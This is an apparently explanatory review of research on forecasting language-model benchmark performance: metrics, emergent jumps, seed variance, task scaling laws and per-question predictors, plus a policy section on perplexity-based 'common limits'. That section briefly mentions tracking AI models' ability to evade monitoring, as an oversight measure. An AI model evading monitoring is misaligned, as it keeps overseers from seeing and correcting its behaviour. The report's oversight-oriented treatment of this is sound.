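The calculation starts with the log probability that the model gives to the correct option, out of all the text it could produce. Exponentiating this gives the probability, and dividing that by the total probability of all the options on offer gives the correct option's share. Accuracy records whether this share is the largest. The Brier score, a continuous alternative, adds up the squared differences between the options' shares and the ideal shares, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others.

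Suppose a question has two options, and a larger model gives both of them more probability:

| Quantity | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Probability of the wrong option | 0.008 | 0.025 |
| Loss on the correct option | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Correct option's share | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Answer | Right | Wrong |

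The answer becomes wrong even though the loss improves. This can happen because the smaller model puts more than 98% of its probability on text that is not one of the answer options. As a model learns what sort of answer a question calls for, every plausible option can gain probability, and a tempting wrong option may gain more than the correct one.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much each step weakens the link between score and scale. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the score and training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log probability of the correct option. Converting log probabilities to probabilities keeps the models in the same order, so it doesn't change a rank correlation. Dividing by the total probability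 of all the options reduced the share of questions above 0.75 to 40%. Switching to the Brier score changed little, but switching to accuracy weakened the link again. The metrics came in the same order in at least 82% of comparisons across benchmarks, model families and statistics.

This complicates the advice from 2023. The Brier score, the continuous metric that removed LaMDA's jumps, does not restore the link with compute, because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. It smooths the curve without making it much easier to forecast.

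Unrelated changes in the wrong options can cancel over a benchmark. If one question goes from right to wrong and another goes from wrong to right, the score stays the same. Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that changes in the wrong options do not average out, which is therefore only partly right. Even so, the average loss doesn't determine the score.

Let the margin on a question be the log probability of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong option. If margins are normally distributed across questions with mean μ and standard deviation s, then

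accuracy = Φ(μ/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With μ = 1, accuracy is 84% if s is 1 and 63% if s is 3. A forecaster needs both numbers, and the loss on the correct option gives neither.

As a remedy, Schaeffer and colleagues propose extrapolating the probability of each wrong option on each question. The probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together, but for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether such extrapolations would be accurate enough to help.

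### Forecasting from models that score zero

Another drawback of continuous metrics is that they usually don't measure the result people care about. Users want to know whether a model can solve a problem, not what probability it assigns to a reference solution. But if all the small models score zero, their accuracy offers no trend to extrapolate. This is one reason scaling laws for downstream tasks are unreliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found a close fit in only 39% of the cases it reviewed.

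van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, keep accuracy as the metric and make the questions easier. They put part of a worked solution into the prompt, either its opening or the whole text with some words masked. In a third method, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences the choice of each token. The amount of help is the hint level H, and H = 0 is the original test. Apart from a floor and a ceiling, they fit

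accuracy ≈ σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

where C is the logarithm of training compute or model size and σ is the sigmoid. In this formula, a given amount of help is worth a fixed multiple of compute. Small models that fail the original questions can therefore show where the curve lies through their scores on the easier ones. The forecast is the value at the larger C with H set to zero.

They tested this on Delphi, a series of models trained with the same recipe, and GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems. Using only models trained with at most 10^20 operations, they forecast the score of a model trained with 10^23 operations to within 3 points of its actual 25.9%. A curve fitted only to the unhinted scores gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across three benchmarks, for Delphi and several families of released models, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

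The smooth rise in hinted scores suggests that the small Delphi models were already improving while their scores on the original questions stayed near zero. The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because a curve fitted to scores near zero can predict almost any score for larger models. In one case, the ordinary curve predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%. The larger models already existed, so the predictions were not made in advance. The method also requires correct worked solutions, which may not exist for the hardest tasks.

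van Adrichem and colleagues also found that they needed several training runs at most compute budgets. When they used only one seed at each budget, the average error of their Delphi forecasts was 10.2 points instead of 3.3. Some of the irregularity in the curve came from the luck of individual runs, which no choice of metric can remove.

### Same recipe, different skills

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps, but that sharp changes also appear in continuous metrics and in the loss on single examples.

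The clearest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found a split between addition models that differed only in their seed. The split remained when they replaced exact match with the highest loss on any token of the answer. This is a fair substitute because a single wrong token makes an exact match fail, but the highest loss changes continuously with the token losses.

For the retrained Qwen2.5-0.5B models, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the distribution of the 80 MMLU losses had a single peak (p < 0.001). The distribution of training loss across seeds did have a single, smooth peak, so a developer watching only training loss could not have seen that the models were dividing into two groups.

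The share of successful runs also depended on the proportion of MMLU questions in the training data. With 5%, most runs scored near zero. With 10%, some scored near zero and others scored higher. With more than 20%, all 80 runs reached roughly the level of random guessing or better. Success mostly required answering in the right format, so this experiment provides little evidence about how models acquire knowledge.

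Using a larger model can raise the average score across training runs but lower the worst score. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a shortcut based on word order. On test sentences where the two disagree, following the rule scores 100% and following the shortcut scores 0%. Models with three layers clustered around 70% because they followed neither consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100%, but some scored 0%.

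When runs split like this, Zhao and colleagues recommend forecasting the chance of success, q, separately from the score of a successful run. The expected score is

q · (mean score if successful) + (1 − q) · (mean score if not)

Suppose the probability q that a trained model has a skill is 0.3 at one model size and 0.6 at the next, and a developer trains one model at each size. The skill will appear at the larger size with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. It will disappear with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%, even though the larger model is more likely to have it. Estimating q takes a lot of compute because it requires repeated training runs. Even with ten runs, the standard error is 16 percentage points when the true value is 0.5.

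### Learning where to look

Baherwani and colleagues traced some of these jumps to attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. A model has many attention heads, each of which distributes a fixed amount of weight over the earlier tokens. A head's attention pattern is sparse if a few tokens get most of the weight. To continue a repeated string, for instance, a model has to find where the current token occurred before and copy the token that followed it.

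The researchers used small versions of Pythia, with ten seeds at each size, and each task was a single prompt. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved copies of the model. The researchers then inserted attention patterns from the later copy into the earlier one. Inserting the patterns of the 16 most influential heads gave the earlier copy most of the later copy's skill, which is good evidence that attention had limited its performance.

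Continuing the repeated string required at least two kinds of attention head, one that attends to the previous token and one that finds the token to copy. If neither is much use alone, improving just one brings little benefit, which may be why the skill appears suddenly. When and how abruptly it appears can't be measured precisely, because for most of the run the saved copies of the model are 1,000 training steps apart.

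Baherwani and colleagues then built tasks in which they knew which inputs each output depended on. In one, each of 16 output bits depended on three of 16 input bits. The loss fell in steps, and one step they examined closely coincided with two attention heads learning which inputs mattered for a single output. In another, each cell in a row took its next value from three neighbouring cells. The models learned this when the rows were short, but with 512 cells they made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers pushed the models' attention towards the right cells, the models learned the task almost at once. Skills that depend on finding a few relevant tokens in a long text may therefore be especially likely to appear late and abruptly.

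These are elementary skills, and the sharpest jumps are in scores on single prompts. Scores on different prompts for the same task can jump at different times, so an average over many prompts should rise more gradually.

An abrupt change inside a model can also be predictable. Induction heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and favour whatever came after it, and they appear suddenly early in training. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, estimate that this happens after about

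574,000 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

training tokens, where B is the number of text sequences in each training step and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. The predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values, and runs with three different seeds gave similar results. A correlation over such a wide range of training set-ups still leaves room for sizeable errors in individual cases.

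Baherwani and colleagues found much more variation between seeds. This may be partly because they recorded success on a single prompt, whereas Aoyama and colleagues measured a head's average attention over a repeated random sequence.

### Evidence from larger models

The experiments with many seeds all used small or partly retrained models. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) goes somewhat further, using eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly between seeds, even when the training data came in the same order. Perplexity was relatively stable, and so were scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. The results show a wide spread in accuracy but not a split into two groups.

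Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found abrupt changes in accuracy within a single training run of OLMo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They tested saved copies of the model on prompts that contain a misleading pattern. In one test, the worked examples are sums whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on. A model that follows the pattern instead of doing the arithmetic gives the next number, which is wrong. Accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The swings also appeared in the difference between the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them.

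Ordinary benchmark scores stayed stable over the same period, so swings this large may be confined to prompts where two strategies compete. All 494 sums in the test contain the same trap, so averaging over them does little to reduce the swings if the model switches strategy on all of them together. Scores on different datasets with the same kind of trap were usually weakly correlated, so an average over several datasets would swing less.

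Wen and colleagues suspect that the text in each stretch of training determines which strategy the model uses. In a preliminary experiment, they got the model to use either strategy consistently by selecting its training text. If they are right, a forecast of this score would need to account for the text used shortly before training stops, not just the model's size and total compute.

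## How much harder is one task to forecast than an average over many?

Forecasts of single tasks usually have larger errors than forecasts of an average, but the size of the gap varies widely. In one study, the worst single-task error was about 500 times the error on the average. In another, the typical single-task error was 1.5 times the error on the average. The size of the gap depends on how many of the single-task errors cancel in the average, and sometimes on luck.

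### Seventeen tasks and their average

The larger ratio comes from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models, with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text. Their forecasts have two steps. The first extrapolates the loss L from training compute and the ratio of training tokens to parameters. The second converts the loss to a share of wrong answers:

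Err(L) = ε − k·e^(−γL)

The constants ε, k and γ come from a fit to smaller models. When k and γ are positive, a given reduction in loss removes more wrong answers the lower the loss is to begin with.

Gadre and colleagues fitted this formula to six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, then forecast the results of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Training all six took about a twentieth of the compute used to train the larger model. The table shows how far off each forecast was, as a percentage of the true error rate. LAMBADA tests predicting the last word of a passage, and ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA consist of school science questions.

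| Result forecast | Trained on C4 | Trained on RedPajama | Trained on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.6% | 25.7% | 82.0% |
| ARC-Easy | 29.0% | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| LAMBADA | 15.0% | 14.4% | 16.6% |
| OpenBookQA | 16.8% | 8.4% | 1.9% |
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.9% |

If a model gets 30% of questions wrong, a forecast with a relative error of 80% would put that rate at either 6% or 54%, which is too far off to be useful. A forecast with a relative error of 0.14% would be far more accurate than any developer needs.

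The low errors on averages make the method look more accurate than it is. When Gadre and colleagues left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the second fit, the error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%, so the smaller error was partly luck. The forecast of the average for another target, a smaller model trained on 900 billion tokens, was off by 3.6%.

The choice of tasks also made the average easier to forecast. Of their 46 tasks, Gadre and colleagues averaged only the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had beaten guessing by 10 points. This rule leaves out tasks on which small models show no sign of progress, which are the hardest to forecast. They report that adding such tasks does not invalidate their results.

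### Six patterns in 46 tasks

Lourie and colleagues revisited all 46 tasks and plotted each task's score against loss. Eighteen tasks (39%) fitted a scaling law closely, and the other 28 fell into five irregular patterns.

| Pattern | What happens to the score as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | It improves along a straight line, after a simple transformation of the loss |
| Inverse | It gets worse |
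| Nonmonotonic | It improves over one range and gets worse over another |
| Noisy | It improves overall, with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | It shows no consistent change |
| Breakthrough | It barely moves, then rises steeply |

CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, is one of the 17 tasks whose average was easy to forecast, yet its own score both rose and fell. An average can therefore follow a smooth curve even if some of the scores in it do not.

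A task's scaling pattern may depend on the experimental setup rather than the task itself. Lourie and colleagues compared these results with a second set of models, which other researchers had trained and tested on ten of the same tasks. In the second set, CommonsenseQA followed a clean scaling law. The two projects differed in details such as model architecture and question wording, and Gadre and colleagues had offered fewer answer choices on CommonsenseQA. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, improved with scale in the first set but seemed to have no trend in the second, because the second set of models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal the trend.

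The 39% figure therefore comes from one collection of models and tasks, and is weak evidence of what share of tasks anyone could forecast in principle. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed biases the two projects share, and that better measurement and fitting techniques may overcome the difficulties. Some of the tasks that showed no trend may have been too hard for models of this size.

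Measurement noise can also make a predictable task look irregular. Suppose a forecaster has three models of increasing size and asks whether the tasks that gained most between the first two also gain most between the last two. A lucky score for the middle model inflates the first gain and shrinks the second. If true gains have variance g across tasks and successive gains have correlation r, and each score has an independent error with variance v, the correlation the forecaster sees is

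(r·g − v) / (g + 2v)

Suppose true gains have a standard deviation of about 5 points across tasks (g = 25), and the real correlation between a task's earlier and later gains is 0.5. On tests of 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so v is also 25. The forecaster would then see a correlation of −0.17 and might conclude that fast improvement on a task predicts slow improvement later. A curve fitted to many models is less affected because each score has less influence on it.

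### Better forecasts of single tasks

Replacing the general loss with a loss measured on the task itself can improve a single-task forecast. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on varying amounts of text. For each task, they fitted a scaling law to the loss on the correct answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts this loss to accuracy, using about 1,400 saved copies of the small models. They used the two fits to predict the accuracy of two open models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Training the small models took 1% of the compute used to train the two larger ones.

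These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter model, in percentage points. The last row is the plain average of the eight tasks above it.

| Task | Forecast | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.3 | 51.6 | −0.3 |
| PIQA | 82.1 | 83.0 | −0.9 |
| Social IQa | 59.9 | 61.6 | −1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 85.3 | 83.2 | +2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6 | 74.1 | +3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.9 | 48.6 | −3.7 |
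| ARC-Easy | 77.2 | 87.2 | −10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.7 | 63.8 | −11.1 |
| Average | 66.38 | 69.14 | −2.76 |

The single-task forecasts missed by 4.2 points on average, and the forecast of the eight-task average missed by 2.8. Averaging helped much less here than it did for Gadre and colleagues because the forecasts for the two ARC tests were both about 10 points too low, so their errors did not cancel. Errors on the other six tasks almost cancelled, leaving their average only 0.2 points too low. The two ARC tests contain the same kind of science question, and for both, the first step of the forecast overestimated the loss and the second underestimated the accuracy that goes with a given loss.

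Chance explains some of the smaller errors. OpenBookQA has only 500 questions, which gives a score near 49% a standard error of 2.2 points, so a miss of 3.7 is unremarkable. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions and a standard error of 1.4 points, and the miss is eight times the standard error. The ARC scores also varied more than most between neighbouring saved copies of the same model. Bhagia and colleagues left out BoolQ and Winogrande because the small models' scores on them did not rise steadily, so their error rates apply only to tasks already screened for predictability.

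A second approach divides the benchmark into groups of similar questions. It starts from a mathematical problem with converting an average loss to an average score. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on one answer and 3.0 on another. It gives the correct answers with probabilities of 0.905 and 0.050, so its expected score is 48%. But the average loss is 1.55, and e^(−1.55) is only 21%. For losses with mean μ and a small variance s²,

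average of e^(−loss) ≈ e^(−μ)·(1 + s²/2)

so a forecast based on μ alone is too low by an amount that depends on how much the questions differ. The gap closes if every question in a group has about the same loss.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, built a method around this. They had eight small models answer every question 100 times and recorded how often each model succeeded. Questions with similar success rates across the eight models formed a group. For each group they fitted

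score = g + (1 − g)·e^(−aC^(−b) − c)

where C is training compute, g is the score from guessing, and a, b and c are constants. They discarded groups with no usable trend and extrapolated the rest to a model with 70 billion parameters. Finally, they converted the forecast for the remaining questions to a forecast for the whole benchmark. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, the groups they kept held only 53% of the questions.

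Across eight benchmarks, the forecasts missed by 1.55 points on average and 2.68 at worst. A single curve for each benchmark missed by 3.10 on average and 6.00 at worst, and a forecast through the loss missed by 5.29 and 9.39. The worst case matters most to a developer who cares about one particular benchmark, because the error on that benchmark can be large even when the average error is small.

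Xu and colleagues calibrated the final conversion on existing models, in some cases one as large as Qwen2-72B. A developer training the largest model in the world would have no comparable model to calibrate on. Without the conversion, and with a simpler way of grouping, the average error was 2.24 points and the worst was 5.26. The method was also less accurate on a model with a different architecture, where the average error was 3.11 points and the worst error was 8.11, slightly higher than the simple curve's 7.86.

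### One factor behind many benchmarks

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, which helps explain why averages are so regular. A simple description of the score of model m on benchmark j is

score = c_j + λ_j·z_m + u_mj

Here c_j is a constant for the benchmark, z_m is the model's general capability, λ_j is how strongly the benchmark score depends on that capability, and u_mj is whatever is particular to that model on that benchmark. Researchers estimate z with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study of "observational scaling laws", which are trends estimated across existing models. In that study, this combination, called the first principal component, accounted for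 about 80% of the variance in benchmark scores.

A plausible reason is that bigger models trained on more text get better at most things, and that many benchmarks require the same reading and reasoning skills. The finding also depends on which benchmarks and models are included. Similar benchmarks run on models that range from very weak to very strong will produce a dominant factor almost automatically.

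Averaging over many benchmarks mostly cancels the particular terms u and leaves the general factor z. Any error in forecasting z also remains, because it shifts every score in the same direction. This is one source of the correlated errors that limit how much averaging helps. With a single benchmark, the particular term remains too. If scores differ between models with a standard deviation of 20 points and 20% of the variance is unexplained, the unexplained part has a standard deviation of about 9 points, which is enough to hide a surprising strength or weakness.

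Pimpale and colleagues measured something close to this by predicting scores on six benchmarks for 38 models, using only earlier models to fit each curve. When they predicted from a model's general factor, calculated without the benchmark in question, the typical error was 6.8 points. The error was 8.0 points with the model's Elo rating, which comes from users choosing between two models' answers. It was 10.2 with training compute and 14.6 with release date.

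In a real forecast, the factor is also unknown. For the best models of their time, extrapolating the factor from the release date and then converting it to a benchmark score gave a typical error of 8.2 points. Using the Elo rating in place of the factor gave 9.5, and fitting a curve of score against release date gave 12.5. Forecasting general capability first reduced the error, perhaps because it draws on more data than one benchmark provides.

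They then used the Elo method to forecast January 2026 scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. When they made the forecast, a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent using their own simple tools solved about 33% of the problems, and the best public agent built on the same model solved 62.2%. They forecast 54% for simple agents and 87% for the best ones. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, scored 80.9%.

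The higher forecast was therefore about six points too high, which is within the method's usual error and much closer than a forecast of no progress would have been. Pimpale and colleagues had expected that their forecasts might be too low, because their method ignored the gains from letting models compute for longer before answering. The lower forecast applies to agents with their own basic tools, so a developer's published score can't test it. One benchmark on one date is a small sample, although a forecast recorded ten months ahead is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards.

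### Small models that nobody tuned

Even the loss, the easiest result to forecast, follows a visible scaling law only if researchers train the small models well. This depends on their choice of hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried many hyperparameter combinations for models with 4 to 34 million parameters and fitted a law to the best result at each size. They then checked the law on models with up to 268 million parameters.

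No law was visible with 4 combinations per size, and 16 were still too few to estimate one reliably. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly. It became accurate with 256. The method of counting parameters made little difference by comparison.

Small models are harder to tune than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Trying four random combinations therefore gives a 28% chance of getting that close at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. Spending the same tuning effort at every size makes small models look worse than they need to, which can exaggerate the benefit of scale.

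Tuning does not remove all the uncertainty from a forecast. Lourie and colleagues fitted several scaling laws, each to an independent sample of 128 runs. The laws agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales, because their estimates of the irreducible loss E varied so much. A forecaster who compares two designs far beyond the data may therefore be comparing two poor estimates of E. This also affects task forecasts, because most of them begin with a forecast of some loss. The extra models take little compute to train, since one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

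### Does equal loss mean equal capability?

Lourie and colleagues assume that models with the same loss have the same abilities, which would let a forecaster treat loss as a complete summary of pretraining. They credit this idea to a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which found that loss corresponds to capability when the training data stays fixed, even if model size, hyperparameters, architecture or tokenizer change. When Lourie and colleagues checked this themselves, two architectures fell on the same curve of accuracy against loss on several easy tasks. The models were small, so the check does not cover the harder skills that only large models have.

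The condition about training data matters greatly. In the earlier study, Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama. On HellaSwag, the two groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4 text, but when it was measured on computer code, the C4 models looked much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching the text reversed which group seemed to be ahead. Loss measures how well a model predicts one kind of text, and training data affects how well that reflects the model's other skills.

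Xu and colleagues found exceptions to the correspondence between loss and benchmark performance, even among models trained on similar data. At the same training loss, smaller models could outperform larger ones on CEval, a benchmark of exam questions. Also at equal loss, models trained with a falling learning rate did worse on GSM8K than models trained with a constant one. These comparisons use training loss, which may partly reflect memorisation. The correspondence may hold better for loss on new text.

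The correspondence implies that two models with a loss of 0.8 will do equally well on a task, but a forecaster can't use it alone to predict how well a model with a loss of 0.7 will do if nobody has built one. The forecaster still has to extrapolate the task's own curve, which can be irregular.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI development

In November 2026 this became a policy question. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and argued that developers should use such figures to set shared safety standards. It proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin,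 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss on OpenAI's test text reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he says he does not know what they will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody had predicted which earlier capabilities would appear at which loss. The proposal does not require such predictions, because developers can use a limit to decide when to stop and test without knowing what the tests will find.

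It is less clear that anyone can predict when a limit will be reached. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Over nine months, the first rate gives a drop of about 0.02 and the second about 0.12. A scaling law relates loss to resources for a given way of training, so it cannot be used to predict when a company will obtain more resources or find a better method. Mowshowitz reports a concern, which he doubts, that the acceleration is an artefact of the measurement, and he notes that OpenAI's test set is small.

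Comparing losses between companies is harder still. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens than OpenAI's. This lowers the loss per token. Suppose the negative log probabilities for a passage add up to 90. The loss is 0.90 if the passage is split into 100 tokens but 0.69 if it is split into 130, which would put the same quality of prediction inside Pachocki's window. Dividing by the length of the text in bytes instead, as Bhagia and colleagues did, reduces this problem. The companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

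Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, but he raised three objections to using loss as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Developers could change the figure through how they train a model or format the test. A limit on loss would also encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Figures from Anthropic and OpenAI support the point about reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the reply. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's losses barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. On that evidence, a limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released in between, including its first reasoning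 models.

These findings are consistent with the correspondence between loss and capability, which concerns models that have only been through pretraining. They show that the correspondence stops being useful for forecasts once later training accounts for much of a model's ability. Pachocki's phrase "other measurements" is compatible with this, and Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool. According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to track three other things: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are much more specific than average loss, so they are likely to be harder to extrapolate.

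## Can success on a single test question be predicted?

A benchmark score is an average of per-example metrics, which are the results for each question. The average does not show which questions a model got right. If two models both score 70%, the share of questions that both answer correctly can be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Forecasters who keep the per-question results can predict success on single questions much better than chance, but their forecasts are less accurate for kinds of questions they have no results for.

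### What scaling studies leave out

Schellaert, Hamon and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Proposal for Scaling the Scaling Laws* that scaling studies summarise both systems and results too heavily. The studies usually describe a system by one or two numbers, such as parameter count, and ignore other design choices that affect performance. They report its results as an average, which can hide groups of questions that improve at different rates.

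Suppose half the questions in a benchmark are easy, and three models of increasing size score 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 on them. On the hard half, they score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The averages are 0.25, 0.45 and 0.65, so extending the straight line gives 0.85 for the next model. But scores on the easy half can't go above 1.0, so if the next model scores 0.4 on the hard half, its average will be only 0.70.

Schellaert and colleagues made the same point with invented results for ten systems on 1,000 questions. They trained a small neural network on the individual results of the seven smallest systems, and it correctly forecast the performance of the three largest, while a curve fitted to the averages did not. They admit the example is exaggerated. The network's input included which of two groups each question belonged to, and they capped its forecasts at 1. In a real benchmark, such groups are blurred and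 hard to identify.

For real benchmarks, they propose predicting each score from features of the system and the question, then combining the predictions. Their formula averages the most likely score on each question, which would be a mistake for answers marked right or wrong. A model with a 60% chance of success on every question would be forecast to score 100%. Averaging the probabilities gives the correct 60%, if the probabilities are accurate.

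### Calibration and discrimination

Forecasts are calibrated if the model gets about 70% of the questions given a 70% chance of success right, and likewise for other probabilities. Discrimination is the ability to tell which questions the model will get right. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. A forecaster who gives every question a 70% chance is calibrated but doesn't distinguish the 300 questions the model will get wrong from the rest. Another forecaster gives 500 questions a 95% chance and the other 500 a 45% chance, and the model gets 475 and 225 of them right. Both forecasters are calibrated and correctly predict the benchmark score, but only the second helps someone decide when to trust the model.

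The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The second forecaster's AUC is 0.80. To measure calibration, researchers group questions with similar forecasts, compare each group's average forecast with its actual success rate, and average the gaps.

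A forecaster can also discriminate well without being calibrated. *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who assigns 0.51 to every success and 0.49 to every failure. The forecaster's AUC is 1, but the probabilities are badly wrong.

### Ability minus difficulty

Item response theory comes from psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental abilities. In its simplest form, the probability that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly is

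p = σ(θ − b), where σ is the sigmoid

Researchers estimate abilities and difficulties together from a table of many models' results on many questions, and can then test a new model on only some of the questions. Suppose the new model correctly answers questions of difficulty −1 and 0 but fails one of difficulty 2. The best estimate of its ability θ is the value at which its probabilities of success on the three questions add up to 2, the number it answered correctly. This gives θ ≈ 1.24. For a fourth question of difficulty 1.5, the forecast probability of success is σ(−0.26), or about 44%.

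Three questions are far too few to estimate θ precisely, though. The standard error of θ is about 1.4, so the chance of success on the fourth question could easily be anywhere from 15% to 77%. With 100 questions of similar difficulty, the standard error falls to 0.25 and the range narrows to between 38% and 50%.

This version also discards information about which questions a model got right. Two models with the same number of right answers on the same set of questions get the same θ, and therefore the same forecast for every other question. Versions with several abilities per model avoid this, but they have more numbers to estimate.

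A bigger limitation is that a question's difficulty is unknown until other models have tried it and someone has marked their answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that the method can forecast a new model's results on old questions but cannot forecast results on new questions. Some variants avoid this problem by calculating difficulty from features of the question.

### Learning from earlier failures

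An assessor is a separate model, trained on past results, that predicts whether an AI system will answer a question correctly. Its only input is the question, so it can make the prediction before the system runs and without access to the right answer.

Pacchiardi and colleagues represented each question by its embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. They trained one kind of assessor on the results of a single AI model. They trained a second kind on the results of many earlier models, and it needed the new model's results on only 100 reference questions. In one test, they trained this second kind on results from OpenAI models up to GPT-3.5 and applied it to four versions of GPT-4. On questions from familiar datasets, it did nearly as well as an assessor trained on about 21,000 of GPT-4's own results. Choosing the 100 reference questions at random worked about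 as well as choosing them carefully.

The assessors' predictions were worse when Pacchiardi and colleagues held back whole kinds of question, such as arithmetic or causal reasoning. In some cases even assessors trained on a model's own results did poorly. They suggest that embeddings may not capture what makes questions hard, or that language models may be inherently unpredictable because their outputs are partly random. Randomness is probably not the main reason, because the researchers used settings that remove nearly all of it, and the same models were more predictable on kinds of question the assessors had seen.

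### Rating what a question requires

Better features do improve predictions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents rubrics for rating a question from 0 to 5 or above on 18 demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other people's beliefs. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A tested model's ability on each scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, it will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0 on those scales, because the second demand is 4 and its ability there is only 2.

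To make the forecasts, the researchers trained a standard classifier on each AI model's results, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with an assessor based on simple word embeddings and with a language model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text. The table gives averages over 15 AI models, weighted toward the stronger ones. Each cell shows the AUC, then the calibration error in percentage points.

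| Questions tested | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned model | Demand ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training questions | 0.81, 3.2 | 0.84, 4.3 | 0.84, 1.1 |
| From new tasks | 0.74, 4.7 | 0.79, 7.5 | 0.81, 2.2 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.48, 11.4 | 0.69, 12.1 | 0.75, 3.7 |

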